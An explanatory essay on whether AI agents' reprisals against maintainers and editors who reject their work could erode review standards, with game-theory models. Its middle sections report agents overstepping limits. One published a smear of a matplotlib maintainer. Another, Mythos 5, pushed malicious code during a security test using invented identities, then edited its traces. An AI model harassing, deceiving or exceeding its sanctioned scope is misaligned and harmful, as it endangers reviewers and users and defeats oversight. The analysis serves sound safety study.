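# Does the risk of reprisal from AI agents drive out strict reviewers?

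## What is the worry about reviewers who turn down AI agents?

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, copy and change. According to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), it forms the foundation of the modern internet, and volunteers look after the vast majority of it. The people who look after a project are called maintainers. Strangers send in changes, and the maintainers accept some and turn down the rest.

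Some of the strangers are now AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools and accounts to act over many steps, with little or no human direction at each one. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and runs it. A few agents have attacked or pressured the people who refused their work. The question of how this affects reviewing arose in February 2026, when an agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib. Shambaugh had closed a change the agent proposed. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) recounts the episode.

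Carefully rejecting an AI agent's contribution helps everyone who uses the software, but any reprisal falls on the reviewer alone. If reprisals continue, careful reviewers may quit or never take the job, and those who remain may be more lenient, which would lower standards without anyone deciding to.

Here, a reviewer is anyone who can accept or reject submitted work, such as code, an article or an audit report. People in other professions call this role a "gatekeeper". A reprisal is harm that a reviewer suffers because of a rejection already made, such as a smear that appears after the refusal. Pressure is an attempt to change a decision before it is final, such as a threat made while a proposed change is still under discussion. The next reviewer who reads a smear may well feel it as pressure too.

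### From submission to decision

On GitHub, a website where projects keep and discuss their code, people propose changes through pull requests. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the contributor makes a separate copy of the code, edits it, saves the edits and opens a request to merge them into the project. Reviewers then read the differences, check automated test results and discuss the change with the contributor, who may revise it. The pull request's page also shows what still has to happen before anyone can merge the change.

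Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, describe the reviewer's job as working out what a change is for, assessing its risks, asking for clarification, weighing the tests and deciding whether the project can safely accept it. According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, a reviewer can comment, approve or request changes. A change is finally refused only when a maintainer closes the pull request without merging it. Anyone who can see a project may comment on a change, so the reviewers who matter here are the smaller number who can merge or close it.

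A reviewer can have good reason to refuse code that works. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, an interview with Nicholas Tindle of the AutoGPT project, points out that whoever merges a change has to maintain it from then on. Rahman and colleagues add that a correct change may be hard to review if it arrives without a rationale, without test evidence, or without anyone who will take responsibility for it.

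The pull request also leaves a record. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) lists five roles that it plays: it groups changes for merging, gives reviewers a place to inspect them, records the reasons for a decision, records who proposed and who approved a change, and gives outsiders a way to contribute. On a public project, a refusal is therefore usually attached to a name, so anyone with a grievance can identify the reviewer.

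### How an agent comes to submit a change

*Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent as a large language model working in a loop. The model takes an action with an outside tool, such as a compiler or a test program, receives the result, and repeats this until the task counts as complete. Opening a pull request is another action of this kind.

Some agents work under close supervision. A developer can assign a logged bug or request to GitHub's agent, Copilot, which writes the change, opens a pull request and asks that developer for a review. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if the project requires approvals, that developer's approval does not count towards the required number, so someone else has to approve the change.

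Other agents run with almost no supervision. In a statement that The Shamblog reprinted, the operator of the agent that submitted to matplotlib said they had told it to schedule its own recurring tasks for finding projects, copying them, writing changes, opening pull requests and responding to issues. When the agent reported a maintainer's comment, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The reviewer may then be the first person to read the change.

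Agents opened 17 million pull requests on GitHub in March 2026, according to the podcast AI & I, which interviewed GitHub's chief operating officer. That figure includes agents working on their operators' own projects, so it greatly overstates how many pull requests volunteers receive from strangers. Still, GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* says that pull requests have never been easier to create and that reviewing one takes a human about as long as it ever did.

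A survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries by Rahman and colleagues suggests that reviewers do not reject a change just because an AI agent wrote it. Respondents wanted a change of limited scope, reasons that fitted the project, evidence that it worked, and an identifiable person who would be responsible for it after the merge.

### Strict reviewers and good reviewers

Strictness is the share of bad submissions that a reviewer rejects. The false rejection rate is the share of good submissions that the reviewer rejects. Suppose a reviewer called Ana receives 100 pull requests, of which 40 are bad and 60 are good. She rejects 38 of the bad ones and 3 of the good ones. Her strictness is 38 out of 40, or 95%, and her false rejection rate is 3 out of 60, or 5%.

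A reviewer who closes all 100 unread has a strictness of 100%, which is higher than Ana's. But the false rejection rate is also 100%, and the project receives nothing. A good reviewer needs both high strictness and a low false rejection rate.

The number of refusals is a poor measure of both strictness and the false rejection rate. Ana turned down 41 pull requests. A careless colleague could turn down the same number, 20 bad and 21 good, and have a strictness of 50% and a false rejection rate of 35%. Anyone who counted only refusals would think the two were equally strict.

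These sums depend on knowing which submissions were bad. A bad submission is any change that would leave the project worse off or that breaks its rules, even if the code works. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) quotes matplotlib's contributing guide, which lists agents that open pull requests under "unacceptable uses" of AI. A maintainer who closes an agent's flawless patch under that rule has made no error. In *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers*, sethmlarson (2026) describes the "Good First Issue", a task that maintainers leave undone so that a newcomer can learn from it. An agent that completes the task correctly takes that chance away from the newcomer.

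Other refusals are harder to classify. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) looked at submissions that maintainers had marked as "slop", or low-quality AI output. Some were duplicates, failed to build or broke the guidelines. Maintainers closed others because the change looked AI-made, and they closed most with no comment. Guesses about whether AI wrote a change can be wrong. In *When the Human Disappears*, Wasser (2026) reports that one maintainer told a contributor that a change looked like AI's work. The contributor answered that they had written it the night before.

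### Three ways for a group to become less strict

Ana and her colleagues Ben, Chloe and Dev have strictness levels of 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%, respectively. Each handles an equal share of the submissions, so the group rejects 80% of the bad ones. Three different events would each lower that figure to 75%.

Ana could leave (attrition), and the average strictness of the other three is 75%. All four could stay while a fifth reviewer, Eli, joins with a strictness of 55% (entry). Or nobody joins or leaves, but Ana, tired of arguments, lets more through until her own strictness falls to 75% (softening).

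| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Eli | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 95% | 85% | 75% | 65% | – | 80% |
| Attrition | gone | 85% | 75% | 65% | – | 75% |
| Entry | 95% | 85% | 75% | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| Softening | 75% | 85% | 75% | 65% | – | 75% |

The software's users get the same result each time. The group used to let through 20 of every 100 bad submissions, and now it lets through 25.

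Attrition and entry are selection effects, which change the average strictness of reviewers by changing who reviews, without changing how any individual behaves. Softening happens when an individual reviewer becomes less strict. The difference matters for repairing the damage, because a campaign to keep Ana in the job achieves little if she is still there but approves what she would once have closed.

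Entry also includes the people who do not join. A candidate as strict as Ana might be about to volunteer, then read about a reprisal and decide not to. The group would have reached 83% if this person had joined. Instead it stays at 80%, and the project's history has no record of the loss. Attrition can also be partial, as when a reviewer keeps the title but stops picking up agents' pull requests. Her standards have not changed, but she no longer applies them to agents' work.

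### The argument in five premises

The worry is an argument about selection, and it needs all of the following:

1. Rejecting an AI agent's work carries an expected personal cost.
2. The cost is greater for reviewers who reject more.
3. The cost changes who stays in the role and who joins.
4. The replacements are not strict enough to make up the loss.
5. The decline is hard to see.

The expected harm from a reprisal is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do, so even a rare reprisal can weigh on reviewers if it is bad enough. The worry would be unfounded if reprisals were so rare or mild that a sensible reviewer could ignore them. It would also lose its force if accepting bad work were just as bad for the reviewer, because of years of upkeep, or if projects automatically closed agents' submissions under a published rule, with no individual's name attached.

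Suppose, with invented figures, that one rejection in a thousand brings a reprisal. A reviewer who rejects 500 agent submissions a year can expect a reprisal every two years, and one who rejects 50 can expect one every twenty. This is the idea behind premise 2. It would be false if reprisals fell on the best-known maintainers, or on whoever wrote the most irritating explanation, regardless of how many submissions they rejected. Even if the premise holds, rejecting more is not quite the same as being strict. A busy reviewer can reject more submissions than a strict one with a short queue, and someone who closes everything unread rejects the most. If reviewers who close everything unread were the first to leave, the group would become less strict, but its false rejection rate would also fall, and the project might be better off.

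Premise 3 would be false if the risk didn't bother reviewers, or if fear drove out strict and lenient people equally. Maintainers also have other reasons to leave. Wasser reports that a discussion among fifteen maintainers at the EuroPython 2026 conference kept returning to the loss of human contact with contributors. In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026), a maintainer burdened by AI-generated submissions mentions several Python groups "taking the year off due to burnout". Neither account is about reprisal, so a shrinking team is not, by itself, evidence for the worry. Reprisals could also lower standards without anyone leaving or staying away, if reviewers became less strict.

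If Ana goes, the group needs a newcomer with a strictness of 95% to bring its average back to 80%. A newcomer at 85%, though stricter than the group's average ever was, would bring it only to 77.5%. Premise 4 would be false if people as strict as Ana were plentiful, or if the prospect of a fight attracted them. Software could also fill the gap. AutoGPT blocks any change whose tests cover too little of the code, and GitHub describes agents that hit this barrier and then write the tests, without a human having to refuse them.

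The worry also assumes that the decline is hard to see, because a bad change, once merged, looks like a good one until something breaks. The decline would be easy to see if the breakage came quickly, or if somebody could check a sample of past decisions against a reliable verdict on which changes were bad. If this premise alone were false, standards would still fall, but projects would notice and could do something about it.

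### Volunteers and employees

Volunteer reviewers can quit at any time without losing income. Many maintainers keep going because they find it satisfying to help contributors fix bugs and teach them something along the way. Wasser writes that AI-assisted contributions are eroding this satisfaction, so volunteers may have less to lose by quitting. A reviewer who would once have put up with a modest threat might now quit over it.

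An employee who quits gives up a salary, so the same threat is more likely to make them soften their reviews or quietly ask for other duties than resign. An employer may be able to pay for a lawyer or issue the refusal in the company's name, which would make it less risky to be strict. But it may also want the work approved, and pressure the reviewer itself. Some open source maintainers, including Tindle, are also employees of the company behind their project. The same campaign of reprisals could therefore drive the strict reviewers out of a volunteer project, while a company's reviewers all stay but approve more.

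## What have AI agents done to people who refused their work?

In at least three incidents in 2026, AI agents attacked or pressured people who had turned down their work. In February, an agent published a post attacking Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer. In March, another wrote a complaint against Wikipedia editors after one of them blocked it. In July, during a British government security test, an agent invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to accept malicious code.

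### The post about Scott Shambaugh

People download matplotlib about 130 million times a month, according to Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog. An agent called MJ Rathbun opened a pull request to make part of the library run faster. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program then about two weeks old that lets people give an agent a personality and leave it working on their own computer. Shambaugh closed the pull request because matplotlib requires a human behind every change who can show that they understand it.

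Another reason he refused was that the project had set this task aside for newcomers. He explained in a follow-up on The Shamblog that describing the task and measuring the speed gain had taken him longer than writing the code would have. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and depended too much on the machine, so they would not have merged anyone's version.

The agent responded by publishing a post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", on its own blog and linking to it in the pull request's discussion. It had searched Shambaugh's past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and the web for personal details, and it presented some made-up details as fact. According to the post, Shambaugh felt threatened by AI and was protecting "his little fiefdom". In a second post, the agent listed what it had learned, including "Research is weaponizable"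 and "Fight back". It later published an apology but left the first post up.

Shambaugh then put together a record of the account's activity on GitHub. He reports in another post on The Shamblog that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. Nobody works like that, so software must have been running the account for most of that time. But the attack appeared eight hours in, and the record can't rule out that somebody typed an instruction to the agent before then.

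### How much did the operator direct?

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack, in a statement that Shambaugh discusses on The Shamblog. They described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to blog often so they could follow its work there instead of receiving messages. They also switched between models from several companies, which meant no single company could see everything the agent was doing. They denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. When the agent reported the criticism it was getting, the operator replied, "you should act more professional". They did not explain why they left the agent running for six days after the attack.

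The operator also released the agent's "soul" document, a text file that sets out its personality. It included the lines "Your a scientific programming God!" and "Don't stand down", but also "Don't be an asshole". It contained no instruction to attack anyone and none of the usual tricks for getting round a model's safety training. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when "Don't stand down" had been added. If the published file is genuine, fairly ordinary instructions to be confident and outspoken were enough to lead the agent to attack someone.

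Shambaugh gave a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without the operator's instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. He supported the first explanation by citing the 59-hour run, how quickly the agent researched and published posts of around 1,000 words, and the contrast between its prose and the operator's misspelt statement. He also thought a troll would have attacked other people and wouldn't have apologised.

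Several facts support the second explanation. The operator is anonymous, could have made up the soul document and was able to message the agent throughout. Somebody also launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story taking off. That could have been a motive for staging it, though Shambaugh thinks outsiders more likely launched the coin. He supported the possibility of a human impostor with a Tsinghua University estimate that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

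Some of Shambaugh's readers were more sceptical that the agent had acted on its own. A commenter called "ag" thought it far more likely that the operator had wanted to punish someone for not appreciating the program. Évelyne, another commenter, found the post too different in tone from the rest of the agent's blog and suspected that a person was playing the agent as a character. These are strangers' guesses, but the evidence doesn't refute them. Shambaugh's percentages are his personal judgement, and part of the case for autonomy comes from the operator, who had good reason to play down their own role.

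Shambaugh argues that it makes little difference whether the agent acted alone or a person ordered the post, because harassment is now easy and hard to trace either way. That seems right for the person under attack, but the difference does affect how often attacks will happen. If the agent acted alone, any agent with a similarly cocky personality file might do the same after a refusal. If a person ordered the post, the number of attacks depends more on how many operators bear grudges, although agents make it much easier to act on a grudge.

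### What Shambaugh did next

Shambaugh spent hours that same day writing a reply. He wrote on The Shamblog that he was unusually well prepared. He had already worked out that the author was an AI agent, and he knew how such agents behaved. He had removed his personal information from data brokers' records and frozen his credit reports. He later asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep its account visible as a public record.

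Shambaugh estimated on The Shamblog that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent, generally where people had linked to the agent's post but not to his reply or the full discussion. The figure is only an impression, but it suggests that a maintainer who published no reply would have received less support. The news site Ars Technica then ran an article with made-up quotations that AI had attributed to Shambaugh. It took the article down and admitted the error.

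In *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, a 9 March interview for a magazine read by actuaries, Weiss asked Shambaugh whether part of him was done with GitHub. "I'm more excited about it," he answered. He found it rewarding to work with other developers and build something that science relies on, and AI tools had made the work faster. He said he had never been afraid, because he knew no unhinged person was behind the rant. He did not think the post was libellous, although he had called it defamatory in February. It bothered him that other people might believe it, and he worried about what someone with worse intentions could do with the same tools.

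The attack did not drive Shambaugh out, and he showed no sign of becoming more lenient. But he called himself lucky, partly because the agent had identified itself as an AI agent. A maintainer who thought an obsessive stranger had written the same post might well have been frightened. Shambaugh also said that nobody lasts long in such a public role without a fairly thick skin. If that is true, current maintainers are people who can put up with attacks, and his reaction is a poor guide to how someone still deciding whether to volunteer would feel.

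### The agent that complained about Wikipedia's editors

Wikipedia also depends on volunteers who check what strangers send in. In the first week of March, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing and creating articles on AI safety and long-term forecasting, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. Editors who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated on 6 March. The account soon admitted to being an agent, built with Anthropic's model Claude and running on OpenClaw. Wikipedia already barred people from using AI to write new articles from scratch. One editor posted a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude, the agent stopped responding, and another editor blocked the account.

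A few days later, the editor who had blocked the agent asked what its purpose had been. The agent answered at length on its own discussion page, where a blocked account can usually still write. Someone posted the string again, but it had no effect, and the agent wrote a complaint citing Wikipedia's rules of conduct. It alleged that an editor had called it a "clanker" (an insult for robots), that the string was a form of harassment, and that asking for its operator's identity was an attack on a private individual. The block kept it from filing a formal complaint, so it asked uninvolved editors to consider filing one. It then lost access to its discussion page.

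After the block, the agent kept posting elsewhere. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* (2026) covers a blog post of 12 March in which the agent called the block "fair" but objected to the questions and to the string. On Moltbook, it also warned other agents about the string. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes another passage, in which the agent complained, "I got interrogated about whether I was real enough".

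Its operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial firm Covexent. Jacobs had told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026). Gizmodo reports that he called the ban an "overreaction" and said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience. The blog posts are therefore weak evidence of what an agent does without human direction. It is unclear whether he influenced their wording, and neither Gizmodo nor The Wikipedian attributes the complaint about conduct to him. He may also have intervened before the ban. An editor who looked through the agent's public code found evidence that Jacobs had changed the code between the two uses of the string, which could explain why the second one failed.

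Some editors doubted that TomWikiAssist was a bot. One of them said Wikipedia would have to respond the same way to a human pretending to be an agent. The editors did not back down, and on 20 March Wikipedia adopted a stricter rule against AI-written text. A day earlier, editors had reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored their warnings. According to The Wikipedian, that account stopped editing without complaining or writing a blog.

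### Invented supporters in a security test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models for the British government. In July it tested seven models in 122 runs of a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the limits of the test in 10 of those runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

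In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project unrelated to the test. It created several false identities to press the project's maintainer for approval, but the maintainer refused. When people publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It wrote to a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*).

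AISI, which operated the agent, had not instructed it either to deceive people or to avoid deceiving them. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The faulty prompt does not fully explain what happened, because agents in other runs broke the limits even though they had the instructions they needed.

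AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. It then worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. The investigation found no real-world harm. AISI adds that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided through human vigilance, not a technical barrier.

AISI and Anthropic each published a follow-up on 23 October. During the test, the agent had called its targets "personas" and treated them as part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped it. They took the agent's progress summary from just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements that suggested or said outright that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they let the model continue in a simulation.

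Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample Järviniemi and colleagues observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Yet when they asked it directly, after about four additions it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. They describe this as likely "motivated reasoning". All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to continue. Maintainers who tell such an agent that they are real people may therefore not be able to stop it.

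They also ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in 1% or less. These figures don't measure how often agents pressured reviewers, because an agent could sometimes deliver the code without trying to influence one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra created fake identities in its simulations. But in 89% of runs, Astra's reasoning described the results it was getting as fabricated, so it might behave differently towards real people.

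Anthropic called the July episode "a serious failure of alignment", as Constantin reports, and found that its newer models began the same attack far less often in replays. AISI uses "alignment" to mean whether a model reliably acts as intended. The two organisations disagree about why the newer models did better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Their training may have been better, or they may have noticed they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate the two explanations, because the newer Anthropic models recognised the simulated challenges as alignment tests much more often than Mythos 5 did. Maintainers would benefit from better training, but not from a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test.

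### Which of these were reprisals?

The matplotlib post was a reprisal, since it attacked Shambaugh by name for having closed the agent's pull request. It also put some pressure on him, because a maintainer can reopen a closed pull request. Shambaugh believes the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the change.

It is harder to say whether TomWikiAssist's complaint was a reprisal. The agent complained after it was blocked, and the complaint could have got an editor into trouble. But the agent said that it accepted the block. Its complaint was about what the editors did afterwards, and it appealed to Wikipedia's rules of conduct. Few people would have called the same complaint an attack if a blocked human had written it.

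In the AISI case, the agent pressured the maintainer and used false identities to win approval. After the public challenge, it covered its tracks and considered trying again. This is what one would expect of an agent whose only goal is to get its code accepted, since it had nothing to gain from punishing the maintainer.

Reprisals and invented supporters could weaken review in different ways. A reprisal gives a reviewer a reason to leave, or a candidate a reason not to join. Invented supporters make a bad change look popular, so a reviewer who falls for them becomes less strict without feeling threatened. Of the three cases, only the matplotlib one clearly involves harm that might push strict reviewers out, and that reviewer stayed. There is no mention of a reviewer quitting in The Wikipedian's account or in AISI's incident report.

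### How common is this?

These three cases show that agents can do these things, and that an agent can do them without an explicit order to deceive anyone. Nobody has counted how many refusals agents received or how many of those led to trouble, so we can't tell how often this happens.

AISI's test comes closest to giving a rate of reprisals, because the number of runs is known. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs (21%). But AISI describes only one campaign against a maintainer, which would be one run in 43, or about 2%. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is from less than 0.1% to about 12%. That interval assumes the runs were independent, but some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The filters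 were also off during the runs, and in some of them the faulty prompt made the challenge look unsolvable within the rules. AISI reported no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

Developers and testers have looked for more cases in their own records. By August, AISI had scanned around 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In a separate investigation of four other incidents, Anthropic scanned transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is somewhat reassuring about dangerous behaviour in general, but the scan looked for internet access, not pressure on reviewers, and a nasty blog post about a maintainer might not have counted as severe.

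A rough calculation can rule out some high rates of reprisal. Agents opened 17 million pull requests on GitHub in March 2026. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in a hundred was a submission to a stranger's project that a maintainer refused. That makes 170,000 refusals a month, and if one in a thousand led to a public attack, there would be 170 attacks a month. If attacks had been anywhere near that frequent in early 2026, the attack on Shambaugh would hardly have drawn so much coverage. Shambaugh told Weiss that most of the poor AI-made submissions he was seeing in March still came from people directing chatbots or agents, not from agents acting by themselves. MJ Rathbun kept submitting changes to other projects after the attack and, by Shambaugh's account, attacked nobody else.

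But 170 private threats a month could go unnoticed. In all three known cases, the agents failed to get their way, which may be partly why the cases are known. Shambaugh refused and wrote about it, Wikipedia's editors argued in public, and AISI could read its agent's transcripts. A maintainer fooled by invented supporters would merge the change and have nothing to report. A reviewer who quit after a threat might not tell anyone either.

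## Why does one reviewer bear the risk when everyone shares the benefit?

Nobody knows how often AI agents retaliate, but even a small risk can matter to a reviewer, who personally gains very little from rejecting bad work. Suppose a bad change would do a total harm of B, shared equally among a project's N users, including the reviewer. The reviewer then gains B/N by refusing the change.

The reviewer may also have private reasons to refuse, such as a sense of duty, standing among colleagues, and not wanting the blame if the change causes trouble later. Call the combined value of these reasons d. Against them stands the expected cost of a reprisal, pL, where p is the chance of one and L is the loss it would cause. A reviewer who weighs up only these things will refuse if:

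B/N + d > pL

Refusing is worthwhile for the group whenever B is greater than pL. Since B can be many thousands of times greater than the reviewer's share, B/N, a refusal can easily be good for the group and bad for the reviewer.

Suppose a library has 100,000 users and a bad change would cost each of them 20 cents, or $20,000 in total. If one refusal in 1,000 leads to a public attack that costs the reviewer $5,000 in lost working time and distress, the expected cost of refusing is $5. Refusing saves the users $20,000 in total, so the reviewer clearly should refuse. But the reviewer, as one user, saves only 20 cents and bears the whole $5, and so loses out unless d is more than $4.80.

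Most maintainers would probably put up with $4.80 worth of trouble to keep a bad change out. But if the submitter has already made threats, the chance of an attack might be one in 20. The expected cost is then $250, so d has to be more than $249.80. Some volunteers would still refuse the change, while others might leave the request for somebody else.

Having more users doesn't help. With a million users, the same change would do $200,000 of damage, but the reviewer's share would still be 20 cents. In any large project, B/N is close to zero, so the decision depends on whether d is greater than pL.

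But a maintainer gains more than an average user from refusing a bad change, because she won't have to repair it later. The time she saves is another private benefit that belongs in d. If Ana expects the repairs to take a day of her time, worth $300, she should refuse even under the threat. She has less reason to refuse if the damage will appear years later, when someone else maintains the code.

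### Olson on large groups

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) studied why people often fail to act in their common interest. One of his examples is firms in a competitive market. They would all earn more if they all produced less, because the price would rise. But a single firm that cut its output would lose sales without noticeably changing the price. So each firm produces more, the price falls and they all earn less. For the same reason, no firm wants to pay for a lobbying campaign that would benefit the whole industry.

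Olson defined a public good as something that a group can't feasibly withhold from any member once one member has it. Safe software fits this definition, since a maintainer who rejects malicious code protects users who have never heard of the project. Olson concluded that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not provide such a good unless they are forced to or receive a separate incentive. He pointed out that even states, which can appeal to patriotism, have to collect taxes. For a reviewer, the separate incentive is d.

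One part of Olson's argument doesn't apply to reviewers. He thought members of a large group would hold back partly because nobody would notice one person's contribution, but a single maintainer can keep out a bad change by refusing it. Almost all of the benefit still goes to other people.

Olson allowed that altruists might act for the common good, though he thought this usually made no practical difference. He also wrote that his theory was not particularly useful for studying philanthropic groups, and many open-source projects are partly philanthropic. Volunteers have reviewed strangers' code for decades without anyone forcing them to, which suggests that d is often well above pL. Olson's argument gives a reason to expect trouble if reprisals become common enough to push pL above d.

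### The volunteer's dilemma

Several maintainers can often close the same pull request, so each can leave it to the others. *Let George Do It* points out that in such situations one person's action can protect a group of any size, but each member of a larger group has more reason to think that someone else will act.

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled this kind of problem as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Each of n people decides whether to volunteer without knowing what the others will do. If at least one person volunteers, everyone receives a benefit U, but each volunteer gives up a smaller amount, K. If nobody volunteers, they all get nothing. For maintainers, U is what each gains when somebody refuses a bad change, and K is the burden of refusing it, including the risk of a reprisal.

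Each person does better to hold back if someone else will volunteer, and to volunteer if nobody else will, because U − K is better than nothing. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. In one kind of equilibrium, one person volunteers and the rest hold back, but the game doesn't determine who volunteers. Since everyone is in the same position, the usual prediction is that each person holds back with the same probability, q.

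A volunteer gets U − K for certain. Someone who holds back gets U unless all the other n − 1 people hold back too, which happens with probability q^(n−1). In equilibrium, volunteering and holding back must be equally good, because otherwise everyone would choose the better one:

U − K = U(1 − q^(n−1))

This simplifies to q^(n−1) = K/U, so each person holds back with probability q = (K/U)^(1/(n−1)). The probability that all n people hold back is q^n, or (K/U)^(n/(n−1)). If the cost is a fifth of the benefit, so that K/U = 0.2, the results are:

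| Number of people | Chance that each holds back | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
| 10 | 84% | 17% |

In the model, adding reviewers makes it more likely that nobody will refuse a bad change, and that chance approaches 20% as the group grows. If the fear of reprisals doubled K, which is what a person loses by acting, the chance that none of five people would act would rise from 13% to 32%. Diekmann noted that, in this equilibrium, people do no better on average than if they had volunteered every time.

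### What people did in experiments

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, had people play the volunteer's dilemma in groups of different sizes. As the theory predicts, people volunteered less often in larger groups. But, contrary to the theory, larger groups were also less likely to have no volunteer at all.

*Application: Quantal Response Equilibrium and the Volunteer's Dilemma* reanalyzed their data by fitting a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. Volunteering cost a quarter of what each person gained if someone volunteered. The table compares the standard theory with the fitted model. The last column is calculated from the fitted volunteering rates, assuming people chose independently.

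| Group size | Each volunteers (theory) | Each volunteers (fitted) | Nobody volunteers (theory) | Nobody volunteers (fitted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 13% | 13% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

In groups of 12, people volunteered only somewhat more often than predicted, but with that many people, this was enough to make it unusual for nobody to volunteer. Participants also differed a lot in how willing they were to volunteer, so one version of the fitted model gives each person a "warm glow", an extra payoff for volunteering that has the same effect as d.

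*Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) tested much larger groups. Its 648 participants each played once, with a benefit of €10 and a cost of either €5 or €8 for volunteering. At the lower cost, 31% volunteered in groups of three and 21% in a group of 103, where the theory predicted less than 1%. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, although there was only one group of about 100 at each cost.

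Groups of three were the only ones in which the higher cost made people less likely to volunteer. Of those groups, 67% had a volunteer at a cost of €5 and 41% did at €8. If reviewers behave similarly, threats will do the most damage in projects with two or three maintainers, where few others can step in.

People also differ in whether they will ever help. *The Volunteer’s Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) reports an experiment in which a participant lost money until someone paid to stop the loss. When only one person could help, most did so immediately. With two or four potential helpers, people waited longer and were less likely to help. Yet in the larger groups, the person losing money was more likely to get help and got it sooner. About 30% of participants never helped, and a larger group was less likely to consist entirely of such people.

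Suppose 30% of maintainers would never refuse a change from a threatening agent. The chance that nobody on a project would refuse is 9% with two maintainers picked at random and less than 1% with four. If threats raised the share of unwilling maintainers to 60%, those chances would be 36% and 13%. A large team gives some protection, but less if the same threat frightens most of its members.

These experiments are an imperfect guide to reprisals. Participants knew exactly how much money volunteering would cost them, and the amount was always modest. A reviewer faces a small chance of a serious personal attack, and people may react quite differently.

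### How well does the game fit code review?

Diekmann's game poorly describes a project that assigns each pull request to a particular reviewer. That reviewer can't assume that a colleague will deal with it, and will get the blame for approving something bad. The refusal is still worth more to users than to the reviewer, but assignment makes d larger. With assignment, an attacker also knows exactly whom to pressure.

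The game fits better when any maintainer may pick up a request and a single objection is enough to stop it. Even then, the effect of holding back depends on the site. On GitHub, a change normally stays out until somebody merges it, so a bad pull request doesn't affect the software if every maintainer ignores it. Maintainers who fear a reprisal can leave the request open, although it will add to the backlog and a more lenient colleague may merge it. On Wikipedia, most edits appear immediately, and a bad one stays up until somebody removes it.

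Maintainers can also talk to each other, which the players in the basic game can't do. Diekmann wrote that the game has a definite rational solution only if the players can communicate freely. A team could take turns refusing agents' work, or sign refusals together so that an attacker has no obvious target.

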